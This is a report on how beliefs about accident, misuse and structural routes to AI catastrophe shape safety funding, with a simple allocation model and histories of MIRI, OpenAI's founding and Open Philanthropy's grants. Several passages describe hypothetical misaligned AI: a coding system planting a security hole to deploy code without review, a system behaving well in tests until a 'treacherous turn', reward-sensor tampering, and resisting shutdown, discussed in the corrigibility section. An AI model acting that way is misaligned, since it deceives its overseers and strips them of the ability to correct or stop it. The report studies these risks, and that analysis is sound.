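# How Beliefs About the Route to an AI Catastrophe Shape Safety Research Priorities

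## Accident, misuse and how a belief could become a budget

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field study and test machine-learning models, secure the computers that hold them, advise governments and draft international agreements. AI companies, philanthropic foundations and governments pay for most of this work. Much of the field focuses on catastrophe, meaning harm severe enough to kill a large share of humanity or permanently end human control over the future.

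People who agree that an AI catastrophe is possible disagree about its pathway, or route, which is the chain of causes by which AI would bring it about. Some expect an accident, in which a system does something nobody intended. Others expect someone to use a system deliberately to do harm or seize power. It is harder than it looks to establish whether this disagreement decides which safety work gets staff and money, though that would be natural and people in the field often talk as if it does.

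Any account of how beliefs affect budgets has to distinguish between what people say they believe, what they say they will prioritise, and where their money and staff go. A grant-maker might think an accident is the more likely route to catastrophe, announce that bioterrorism is its priority for the coming year, and then spend most of its money on computer security, which helps against both.

### The routes

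Accident risk is the risk of catastrophe from AI behaviour that neither a system's makers nor its users intended. A small-scale example, from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. At the scale of a catastrophe, the main form is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for very capable AI, separates misalignment from mistakes. An AI agent makes a mistake if it overloads a power line because it had no record of overdue maintenance. A coding system is misaligned if it has learned to get its code deployed rather than to write good code, and plants a security hole so that it can later deploy more without review. The cause of that harm lies in the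 system or its training, where an investigator could in principle find it. In the worst case, misalignment ends in loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems.

Misuse risk is the risk that people will cause a catastrophe by deliberately using AI to do harm. Everyday examples of misuse include deepfakes and automated phishing, and the usual large-scale example is a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an expert forum, warned that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design lowers the expertise an attacker needs. A person or small group could also use AI that obeys them to seize lasting, unchecked power. This AI-enabled human takeover is deliberate, but some definitions of misuse do not cover every case. Shah and colleagues count only harm that a user causes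 against the developer's intent, which excludes a takeover by the developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, include a system's designers among its possible misusers and regard misuse by designers as the most straightforward scenario.

Structural risk is the risk that competition and incentives around AI lead to harm even when no system is faulty and no user has bad intentions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but contested reading, this helped cause the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could put similar pressure on nuclear deterrence. If AI improved data processing enough for one state to track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear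 losing its ability to strike back, and so escalate early in a crisis. This could happen even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting.

Real events do not always fit neatly into either accident or misuse. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the crash a clear example of an accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors while Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to argue that talk of accidents and misuse tends to focus on only the last step in a causal chain. Others dispute whether harm caused by negligence should be called an "accident"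 at all, a disagreement that recurs throughout the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*.

Official vocabulary differs again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions. Its systemic risks come from widespread deployment of AI across society, and the two it covers at length are risks to labour markets and human autonomy. This category overlaps with structural risk but is not the same, and the EU's AI Act uses "systemic" in yet another sense. Anyone comparing what two organisations fear therefore has to check first that their categories cover the same risks.

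### The work that goes with each route

The usual remedies for accidents are alignment research, which aims to give a system the goals its developers intend, and interpretability research, which aims to explain a model's outputs from its internals. A central difficulty is that people cannot easily judge the work of a system more able than they are. Shah and colleagues describe one proposal in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, so that if one copy makes a subtle error, the other can expose it. The developer then trains the model on the judge's verdicts.

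Work on preventing misuse begins with testing whether a model can do anything seriously dangerous. Developers set the rules for this in a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which capabilities require which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the level at which the policy requires stronger protection, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors for attempts to get round the refusals and may restrict access to vetted users. The developer also guards the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who steals them can retrain the model to stop refusing. Work on misuse also includes biosecurity measures outside AI companies, which make dangerous pathogens harder to obtain and outbreaks easier to contain.

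Believing that the main risk is structural leads to work on policy and coordination. Within a country, regulators and courts can change the incentives that led Uber's engineers to switch off a brake. No authority can do this between countries, so the work there is to build norms, agreements and the technical means to check compliance.

Routes to catastrophe and remedies match only loosely, because some safety measures address both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues drew their categories where the mitigations differ, which partly builds the match into the definitions, yet several mitigations still appear twice. Monitoring can catch a user trying to extract instructions for an attack or a misaligned model trying to do something its developers would forbid. Access controls keep outsiders away from the weights, and they also limit what the model itself can reach inside the company,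 since the plan for misalignment treats the model like an employee nobody fully trusts. Outsiders therefore learn very little about which of the two a company fears from the fact that it hires security engineers.

Some work may even reduce the risk of accidents while increasing the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a would-be dictator cannot do much with a powerful system that ignores instructions. Alignment techniques make systems predictable and responsive to their operators, which is what a malicious operator needs, and a designer can use the same techniques to overwrite good goals with bad ones. Developers also train models to be harmless, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that people have so far found ways around this training, and that a model never trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous to begin with. They call the matter necessarily speculative,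 and they examine only a few techniques. They also think some work avoids the tradeoff. Research that keeps a system's behaviour stable under attack does not enable misuse as directly, and easing the race between developers should lower both risks. If they are even partly right, someone who fears misuse most has a reason to be selective about alignment research, however likely they think accidents are.

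### A model of the choice

Funders often judge a cause by its importance, its neglectedness (how little others already spend on it) and its tractability (how much a given amount of extra work would reduce the risk). Karnofsky applied these criteria to AI in 2016 for the foundation Open Philanthropy, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the series that includes *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* connects them to explicit formulae. The model below combines them in about the simplest way possible. It is an illustration made for this report, and no funder is assumed to follow it.

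A funder has a budget B to divide between work on accidents and work on misuse. For each route, p is the probability the funder gives it, t is its tractability, x is what the funder spends on it and z is what everyone else spends. The funder chooses the two values of x, neither of them negative and together equal to B, so as to maximise

sum over routes of p × t × ln(x + z).

The logarithm means that each doubling of total spending buys the same improvement, so going from $10M to $20M helps as much as going from $100M to $200M. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that returns should be roughly logarithmic in any area with many dissimilar problems, because people take the cheap and rewarding ones first. He points to drug research, where US approvals have followed roughly a straight line over time while the resources behind them grew exponentially.

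An extra dollar on a route is worth p × t / (x + z). At the best split, this value is the same for accidents and misuse (unless one route gets nothing from this funder), because otherwise the funder could do better by moving a dollar to the route with the higher value. When the two values are equal, total spending on each route, including everyone else's, is proportional to p × t. The funder can calculate its own spending on each route by adding B to what others spend on both, dividing the sum in proportion to p × t, and subtracting what others already spend on that route.

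Engineers use the same mathematics, without the weights p × t, under the name water-filling. In *Water Filling in Communications*, Gowers, Hill and colleagues divide one unit of power among three channels with floors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The best division is 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, which raises every channel to the same level. Money that others have already spent corresponds to the floor, so the funder adds less where others have spent more.

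In every row of this table, the budget is $100M and the funder believes that 70% of the risk comes from accidents and 30% from misuse.

| Circumstances | Funder's spending on accidents | Funder's spending on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tractability, nobody else spends | $70M | $30M |
| Misuse work three times as tractable | $44M | $56M |
| Equal tractability, others already spend $60M on accidents | $52M | $48M |
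| Misuse work three times as tractable, and others already spend $60M on accidents | $10M | $90M |

In the second row, the weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for accidents and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for misuse, which gives shares of 44% and 56%. In the third, total spending is $160M, of which accidents should get 70%, or $112M. Others have supplied $60M of that, so the funder adds $52M. With both changes, a funder who thinks an accident is more than twice as likely as misuse spends nine times as much on misuse as on accidents. With equal tractability, the funder spends nothing on accidents once others spend about $233M on them.

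The same belief can therefore lead to very different budgets, and nobody can infer a funder's belief from its budget alone. The $44M and $56M in the second row could also come from a funder who finds both kinds of work equally tractable and thinks misuse is slightly more likely than accident. Similarly, two funders could both split their money evenly, one at 50% accident with equal tractability and the other at 75% accident with misuse work three times as tractable. For the funder in the table, tractability is a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger one. If nobody else is spending, misuse work gets the larger share once it is more than about 2.3 times as tractable as accident work.

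The overall probability of an AI catastrophe does not affect how people divide a fixed safety budget. Two people who put that probability at 1% and 50% respectively will divide the budget the same way if both attribute 70% of the risk to accidents, though they may disagree greatly about whether to have a safety budget at all.

The logarithm may be wrong for a young field. Cotton-Barratt says returns may be higher than logarithmic at the start of a field and lower at the end, and he cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found something closer to a square root in new fields. With a square root, the funder in the first row would give accidents $84M instead of $70M, because spending on each route is then proportional to the square of p × t. The model also leaves out work that serves both routes. Suppose a dollar of monitoring does as much against accidents as a dollar of alignment research,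 and as much against misuse as a dollar spent on refusals. The funder should then put everything into monitoring whatever the value of p, so the belief has no effect on the budget. Shared work is worth funding even when it is less effective than this, as long as each dollar does more than half as much on each route as a dollar of specialised work.

Beliefs still affect budgets. If tractability and other people's spending stay fixed, a funder who raises the probability they assign to accidents from 70% to 80% shifts $10M towards accident work under the conditions in the first row, and $16M under those in the third. This effect is visible when comparing funders who face the same circumstances, but hardly visible in a single organisation's accounts.

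### What else could explain the choice

The model already includes tractability and neglectedness, and developers cite both. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, and because many people are already making systems more capable, which they regard as a large part of the solution. They leave out structural risks because they think a developer can do little about problems that need new norms or institutions. Someone who looked only at the resulting research would find little work on either risk and might wrongly conclude that Google DeepMind considered both improbable.

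Staff skills affect research priorities because a problem's tractability depends on who is working on it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in 2019 that people concerned with misuse looked to experts in other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology, for lessons, while people concerned with accidents looked to machine-learning scientists and engineers. An AI company employs hundreds of machine-learning engineers and may have only a handful of biologists. It could end up doing mostly alignment research because that is the work its staff are equipped to do. Senior staff time can also be scarcer than money, as it was when Karnofsky made the case for AI as a priority.

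Commercial incentives also affect which safety research companies fund. A model that follows its operator's wishes is a better product, so a company might pay for substantial alignment research even if it ruled out a catastrophic accident. A model that refuses to help with crimes protects the company from scandal and lawsuits. But competition can weaken safety efforts, as it did at Uber, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before risk management. Foundations face less commercial pressure, so they are a useful comparison. If developers and foundations with similar beliefs fund different work, commercial incentives are a plausible explanation.

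Timelines, people's estimates of when very capable AI will arrive, affect which research they expect to be ready in time. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030, so they favour measures that a developer can quickly add to its current way of building models. They think slower research, such as formal methods, also deserves investment, but not as a leading developer's main approach. Two people who agree about the route to catastrophe can therefore fund different research because one expects very capable AI in five years and the other in twenty-five.

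The most awkward possibility is reverse causation, in which the job or the grant forms the belief. Someone who joins an alignment team spends the day with colleagues who worry about misalignment, reads their papers and earns a salary that depends on the problem being real. Karnofsky had a similar worry, that people he funded to think about misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible. He also feared an "echo chamber" of close advisers and like-minded friends, who could shape both a funder's beliefs and its grants, so that the two would match even though neither caused the other. A survey that finds alignment researchers more worried about misalignment than biosecurity researchers are is equally consistent with all of these explanations.

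A good test would record people's beliefs before they make any choices, ideally before they enter the field or a funding round opens, since a reason given afterwards may be a justification. It would compare people who hold different beliefs but face the same opportunities, and it would track their money and working hours, because an announced priority is only a statement. For example, a foundation could ask each of its grant-makers for their probabilities in advance, give each a separate $100M and count the grants a year later. On the model's simplest assumptions, a grant-maker who saw a 70% chance that a catastrophe would come from an accident would spend $20M more on accidents than a colleague who put that chance at 50%.

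Even then, the foundation should also ask how tractable people think each risk is, since those who find a risk likely may also find it solvable. It should decide in advance how to count work, such as monitoring, that belongs to more than one route. It would learn most from grant-makers who changed their minds between rounds without changing jobs. If their grants shifted to match their new beliefs while their colleagues' grants stayed the same, employment and skills would be unlikely to explain the shift.

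## Two fears at the founding of the field, 2000–2015

In 2000 hardly anyone was spending money to prevent an AI catastrophe, whether from an accident or from misuse. Because the two were about equally neglected, early choices between them depended more on what people believed and what they knew how to do. By the end of 2015, some people worried about AI had paid for research in mathematics and computer science meant to keep a powerful system under control, while others had set up a laboratory to build powerful systems before Google did.

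### From a capable system to loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first he wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, because he expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to work out for itself what was right. Within a few years he decided it would not, and the institute turned to the problem of giving such a system good goals, which he called Friendly AI. His work changed with his belief, but this is only one case, and the fullest account of it comes from essays he wrote in 2008, several years later.

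Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made it at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system that is about as good as its makers at designing AI can improve its own design, the improved version can do so again, and the gains may compound quickly. The first system to get this far could then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

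What happens next depends on the system's goals. Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a superhuman system could have almost any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. He also argues that very different goals lead to the same intermediate goals. A system will make more paperclips, or cure more diseases, if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and acquires more resources. It therefore has a reason to resist people who try to switch it off or change its goal.

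The remaining steps are that the makers would get the goal wrong and fail to notice. Human values are hard to write down, and a system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Testing might not reveal the mistake, because a system that was still weak would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls the later change in behaviour the "treacherous turn". People would then have lost control, although nobody had intended harm.

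Much of this argument depends on AI improving quickly. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected progress to come from many organisations building on one another's work, with no single project getting far ahead. In that case people would have time to find and fix mistakes, and a badly designed system would have rivals. The argument also depends on the claim that good goals are hard to specify, because the independence of intelligence and goals shows only that a superhuman system could have a terrible goal, not that it is likely to.

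Someone who accepts the whole argument cannot rely on trial and error, because there may be no recovering from the first serious error. MIRI therefore looked for ways to guarantee that a system would be safe before it was built. Suppose a system rewrites itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. According to Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a formal system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. A system therefore cannot prove in general that a successor using the same formal system will prove only true statements. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked through the consequences in 2013. The simplest workaround is for each version to use a weaker formal system than the last, but then every rewrite reduces what the system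 can prove.

MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford studied AI off switches in *Corrigibility* (2015). If finishing a task is worth 10 to a system and shutting down is worth 0, the system gains by disabling its switch. Its designers could add a bonus for shutting down equal to the difference, so that both outcomes are worth 10 and the system has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch. But it then also has no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new system it builds. None of the paper's proposals met all the requirements it set out.

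The fear of an accident explains why MIRI wanted guarantees in advance, but it only partly explains why MIRI chose logic. The other reasons were that nobody had a superhuman system to experiment on, mathematics needs no expensive computers, and MIRI attracted people who were good at it.

### The 2015 grants

Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January he pledged $10M to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded in 2014. The institute planned to give away about $6M in a first round, and Open Philanthropy, then new to funding AI work, added $1,186,000. In July the institute chose 37 teams from almost 300 proposals, and Tegmark (2015) announced them in *And the winners are…*. The teams were to receive about $7M over three years for research in computer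 science, law, policy, economics and other fields.

Several projects addressed the difficulties raised in Bostrom's argument, though in a form that suited existing machine learning. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) mentions work on teaching AI to infer people's preferences from their body language, and on a system that could explain its decisions. MIRI was among the recipients. AI Impacts, a project that studies how and when advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that this and a smaller grant from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were enough for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

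The programme also paid for work on deliberate harm. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports $136,000, about 2% of the total, for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". The largest award, $1.5M or about a fifth of the total, went to a policy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. The case for the centre cited dangers from "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments as well as from the technology itself, so the award can't be assigned to one route. The mix of grants also reflects who applied. A machine-learning professor who wanted a grant to keep AI "robust and beneficial" would naturally propose machine-learning research, whatever Musk feared most.

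### A rival to Google

Five months later, Musk helped launch OpenAI. His later lawsuit against it made public many of the founders' private messages, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. In June he proposed that the new laboratory create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, because a future with power spread widely seemed the safest, and Musk agreed to everything.

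Musk explained his own reasons most clearly in a November 2015 email, described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He wanted to call the laboratory Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He also offered to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla, writing that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".

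The fear of an AI monopoly led to very different action from MIRI's. Alignment research does little to help if the danger is a powerful system that obeys the wrong owner. A ban would deal with that danger, but Altman thought one impossible, which left competition. People who feared a monopoly could therefore rationally fund work to make AI more capable, though to someone persuaded by Bostrom this looked like funding the danger itself.

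OpenAI's openness was supposed to keep it from becoming another monopoly. When *Wired* asked about this in March 2016, Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, drafted the reply that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This works only if defenders can keep up with attackers and no system suddenly pulls far ahead. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had already raised this problem in a January email to Musk, warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Earlier releases of the email had blacked out his name. Hassabis had a competitor's interest in the matter, but Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely conceded the point. He replied that if progress was sudden and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough computers to build unsafe AI. He concluded,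 and Musk agreed with a "Yup", that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but that sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

The nonprofit structure freed the laboratory from any duty to make money for shareholders and let the founders put conditions on dangerous technology. Altman proposed a safety board as a "second key" for risky releases, and later proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent. The structure also gave the founders something to offer researchers whom Google could pay more. Altman told Musk that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side, though OpenAI still raised its founding researchers' salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. Musk cared less about this structure than about competing with Google. In November 2015 he suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would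 probably be better, and a year later he wondered whether the nonprofit had been a mistake because it lacked urgency.

OpenAI's public launch statement is weaker evidence of what the founders feared because it was meant to attract recruits. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, and they edited its opening with that in mind. In the version that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced on 11 December, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's own website lacks the word "safely". Both fears appear in the statement's warning about the damage that human-level AI could do if "built or used incorrectly".

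The sum in OpenAI's announcement was also partly for show. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100M. Musk said they needed a much bigger number to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not, so the statement announced commitments of $1 billion. By March 2024, according to OpenAI, the nonprofit had raised less than $45M from Musk and more than $90M from everyone else. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk put his contribution at $38M at trial. That is nearly four times his pledge to the Future of Life Institute, but a laboratory costs more than a grant programme, so the ratio is weak evidence of which route to catastrophe he thought more likely.

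### What the emails and the trial add

In September 2017, after OpenAI's founding, the founders were negotiating a for-profit version of it, and one proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship", now the best-known phrase in the emails. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across the board. The two men said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. The email confirms that the founders worried about AI-enabled human takeover, but it doesn't show how they worded that worry in 2015.

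Sutskever and Brockman's email is better evidence of sincerity than the launch statement, because objecting put their largest donor's support at risk. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Still, both men had shares and jobs at stake, and they admitted in the email that the prospect of financial return had kept them from objecting sooner. Musk's position is harder to reconcile with a general fear of concentrated power. He had called for AI that no one person controlled, then sought initial control of the company himself, though he said this would change quickly.

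The founders still worried about accidents. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a call that month in which Sutskever used Yudkowsky's vocabulary to describe a possible mission of minimising existential risk "by building friendly AGI". In January 2018 Brockman wrote that it did not matter who won if everyone died. He also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Anyone who expected that could reasonably see the question of who would control AI as harder to solve, even if they thought an accident would be just as bad.

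Both parties to the lawsuit publicised the messages that helped their case. Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI published a longer extract from the notes to show that he was asking how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of company that was "essentially philanthropic". The emails from 2015 have the advantage that nobody wrote them for a court, but Altman was writing to a rich man already alarmed about DeepMind, and had good reason to describe the project in terms that would appeal to him.

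At the trial, which opened in Oakland in April 2026, Musk gave a more personal motive. He testified that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* also reports his claim that Page would not mind AI wiping out humanity as long as AI survived. Musk had a lawsuit to win, but well before anyone sued, Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* had described Page making the same accusation. If Musk's account is right, he objected to Google's control partly because he thought Page would be careless about a catastrophe, and the two fears were more closely connected in his mind than the name Freemind suggests.

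OpenAI's lawyer gave the jury another explanation, saying that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company and left when he could not have total control (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, 2026). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). The court did not decide between the two accounts. The judge had also made clear that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI (AP, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026).

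In July 2026 Musk conceded that the plan might have backfired. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he said founding OpenAI, and the later departure of the staff who started its competitor Anthropic, unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow.

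## Funders divide accidents from misuse, 2016–2019

While Musk was turning to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, which had added to his 2015 grants, made AI one of its own priorities. The foundation, called Coefficient Giving since 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, published his reasons for prioritizing AI in May 2016, before the foundation had made most of its AI grants, so readers can compare what he expected with what it later funded.

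### Karnofsky's statement

Karnofsky was concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years, and he sorted the dangers by how the harm would happen.

In his misuse scenario, AI speeds up the invention of other powerful technologies, which authoritarians, terrorists or anyone else seeking power could then exploit. He thought the possible damage was nearly limitless. In his accident scenario, AI systems pursue their assigned goals in increasingly effective and unexpected ways. Programmers might specify a goal that differs from the one they intend, or a system might fail to notice that its circumstances have changed. His main example is a system trained to maximise a reward signal, as DeepMind's Atari player was trained to maximise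 its score. Outside a game, a sufficiently capable system could get the most reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then avoiding being shut down. It might be able to do this only once it was sophisticated and had plenty of real-world data, so it would look safe in earlier tests.

He also listed "other risks" from the widespread use of AI, with unemployment and inequality as his main examples. He tentatively ranked these lower because he expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond, they were less likely to amount to a global catastrophe, and other people were already paying them somewhat more attention. The first and third reasons concern whether his foundation's money was needed at that time, rather than how bad the harm would be.

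Karnofsky did not say whether he thought accidents or misuse more likely. He had a rough impression that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take, but he could imagine changing his mind significantly within a year. In an earlier investigation, his foundation had said that the use of AI as a weapon or a tool of social control was potentially as important as loss of control, and less studied. Under the foundation's criteria, equal importance and greater neglect favour work on misuse, but tractability was a difficulty. Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who advised the foundation, suggested that AI's effect on the military balance between countries might be one of the most serious and understudied risks, but also one of the hardest to address.

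In the 2016 statement, Karnofsky proposed different kinds of remedies for accidents and misuse. For accidents, he could list technical problems that researchers might start on immediately, such as getting systems to learn people's values or to detect unfamiliar situations. For misuse, he wanted institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments and companies should respond to various scenarios, so he was calling more for a new field than for particular projects. He also thought policy work could backfire. He expected that regulation in 2016 would probably slow useful research or drive it abroad, and he feared that publicity about misuse would make misuse more likely.

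He argued that the results of technical work on accidents could affect how much attention misuse should get. Researchers had very different intuitions about how hard accidents would be to prevent. If technical work found highly promising solutions, accidents would look much less serious and attention could usefully move to misuse. If accidents turned out to be a large and difficult problem, technical work on them would be extremely valuable. The work would be justified in either case, so a funder could accept this argument while believing that misuse was the more likely route to catastrophe.

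Karnofsky's argument is weakest in treating difficulty as a reason to spend more, because another million dollars may achieve very little if a problem is hard enough. He did not say how hard preventing accidents would have to look before he gave up on technical work, or how promising the solutions would have to be before the foundation turned to misuse.

To test its plans, the foundation approached AI researchers it had no strong relationship with, and made a particular effort to find critics. It requested 35 conversations and had held 25 when Karnofsky published. About three-quarters of them were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The foundation met fewer strong sceptics than it expected and became slightly more confident. But a few prominent people it suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of the researchers it did talk to had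 not thought much about the subject. Their general support is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, and weaker evidence about whether accidents or misuse deserve more money.

Karnofsky's worry that he was in an "echo chamber" looks more serious given that his advisers included Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who all did research on preventing accidents. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) discloses that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. These ties don't show that friendship produced the priority on accidents, since he may have trusted them because he found their arguments good. Amodei had also warned the foundation about military uses of AI, so Karnofsky was not hearing only about accidents.

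### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's grants database has no column that separates accidents from misuse. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* counts 107 grants in the database under one heading, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so anyone who wants to separate the two has to classify each grant individually.

Most of the money for technical research went to universities. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley opened in 2016 with $5.5M, and Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal received $2.4M in 2017. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* reproduces the page for a grant to Steinhardt, by then a professor, to pay students working on robustness and value learning. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a three-year grant to MIRI, which was further from mainstream machine learning. Open Philanthropy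 also supported doctoral students to enlarge the field, and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the sum for each year's class. The largest policy grant by far established the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

| Recipient | Year | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | $5.5M | Technical research |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30M | Technical research and policy |
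| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | 2017 | $2.4M | Technical research |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75M | Technical research |
| CSET | 2019 | $55M | Policy |
| Steinhardt's group at Berkeley | 2019 | $1.1M | Technical research |
| AI Fellowship, two classes | 2019–2020 | $4.6M | Field-building |

Although these are only selected grants, they show that a foundation worried about accidents also spent substantial sums outside technical research. CSET received about three times as much as all the technical and fellowship grants in the table combined, excluding OpenAI.

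The OpenAI grant is hard to assign to either side. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in late 2020, gives a rough guess that between 35% and 90% of it ($10.5M to $27M) supported governance, meaning the norms, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. Governance therefore received between a quarter and almost two-thirds of the roughly $42M that the table shows for 2016 and 2017.

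Open Philanthropy justified this grant by the value of working closely with a leading laboratory, not by the likelihood of either route. When OpenAI asked about money for safety research, the foundation proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. The foundation expected the partnership to do more good than funding any one line of research or preparing for any "specific scenario and specific risk". It also reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. This second argument rests on a belief about timelines and would support the grant whether the funder feared accidents or misuse.

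Policy grants are also a poor measure of concern about misuse. Open Philanthropy used some of them to support research on how to be confident that advanced AI systems will work as intended, which concerns accidents. As an example of a catastrophe that would not require very advanced AI, it described an unintended nuclear war caused by automating parts of American and Russian nuclear command. Governments would have to prevent such a war, even though it would not involve misuse.

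The timing of the policy grants is easier to explain by who was available to do the work. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), then the foundation's programme officer for AI, wrote that machine-learning departments already contained people with the skills for alignment research, and that a funder could reach them by paying professors to take on students. He could find no comparable academic home for people who combined an understanding of geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning. The foundation was "not really sure how to build this field", so its policy grants were scattered and experimental.

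The later record fits his account. Open Philanthropy lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that aimed at least partly to affect governance, and estimates that more than 90% of the support in 22 of them went to governance work. Only four of those 22 date from before 2018, while 14 are from 2020. The foundation says its yearly spending depended on staff time and especially on which opportunities turned up. CSET was one, because its founding director, Jason Matheny, had just finished running a US intelligence research agency. A funder whose view of the two routes never changed could have made the same sequence of grants.

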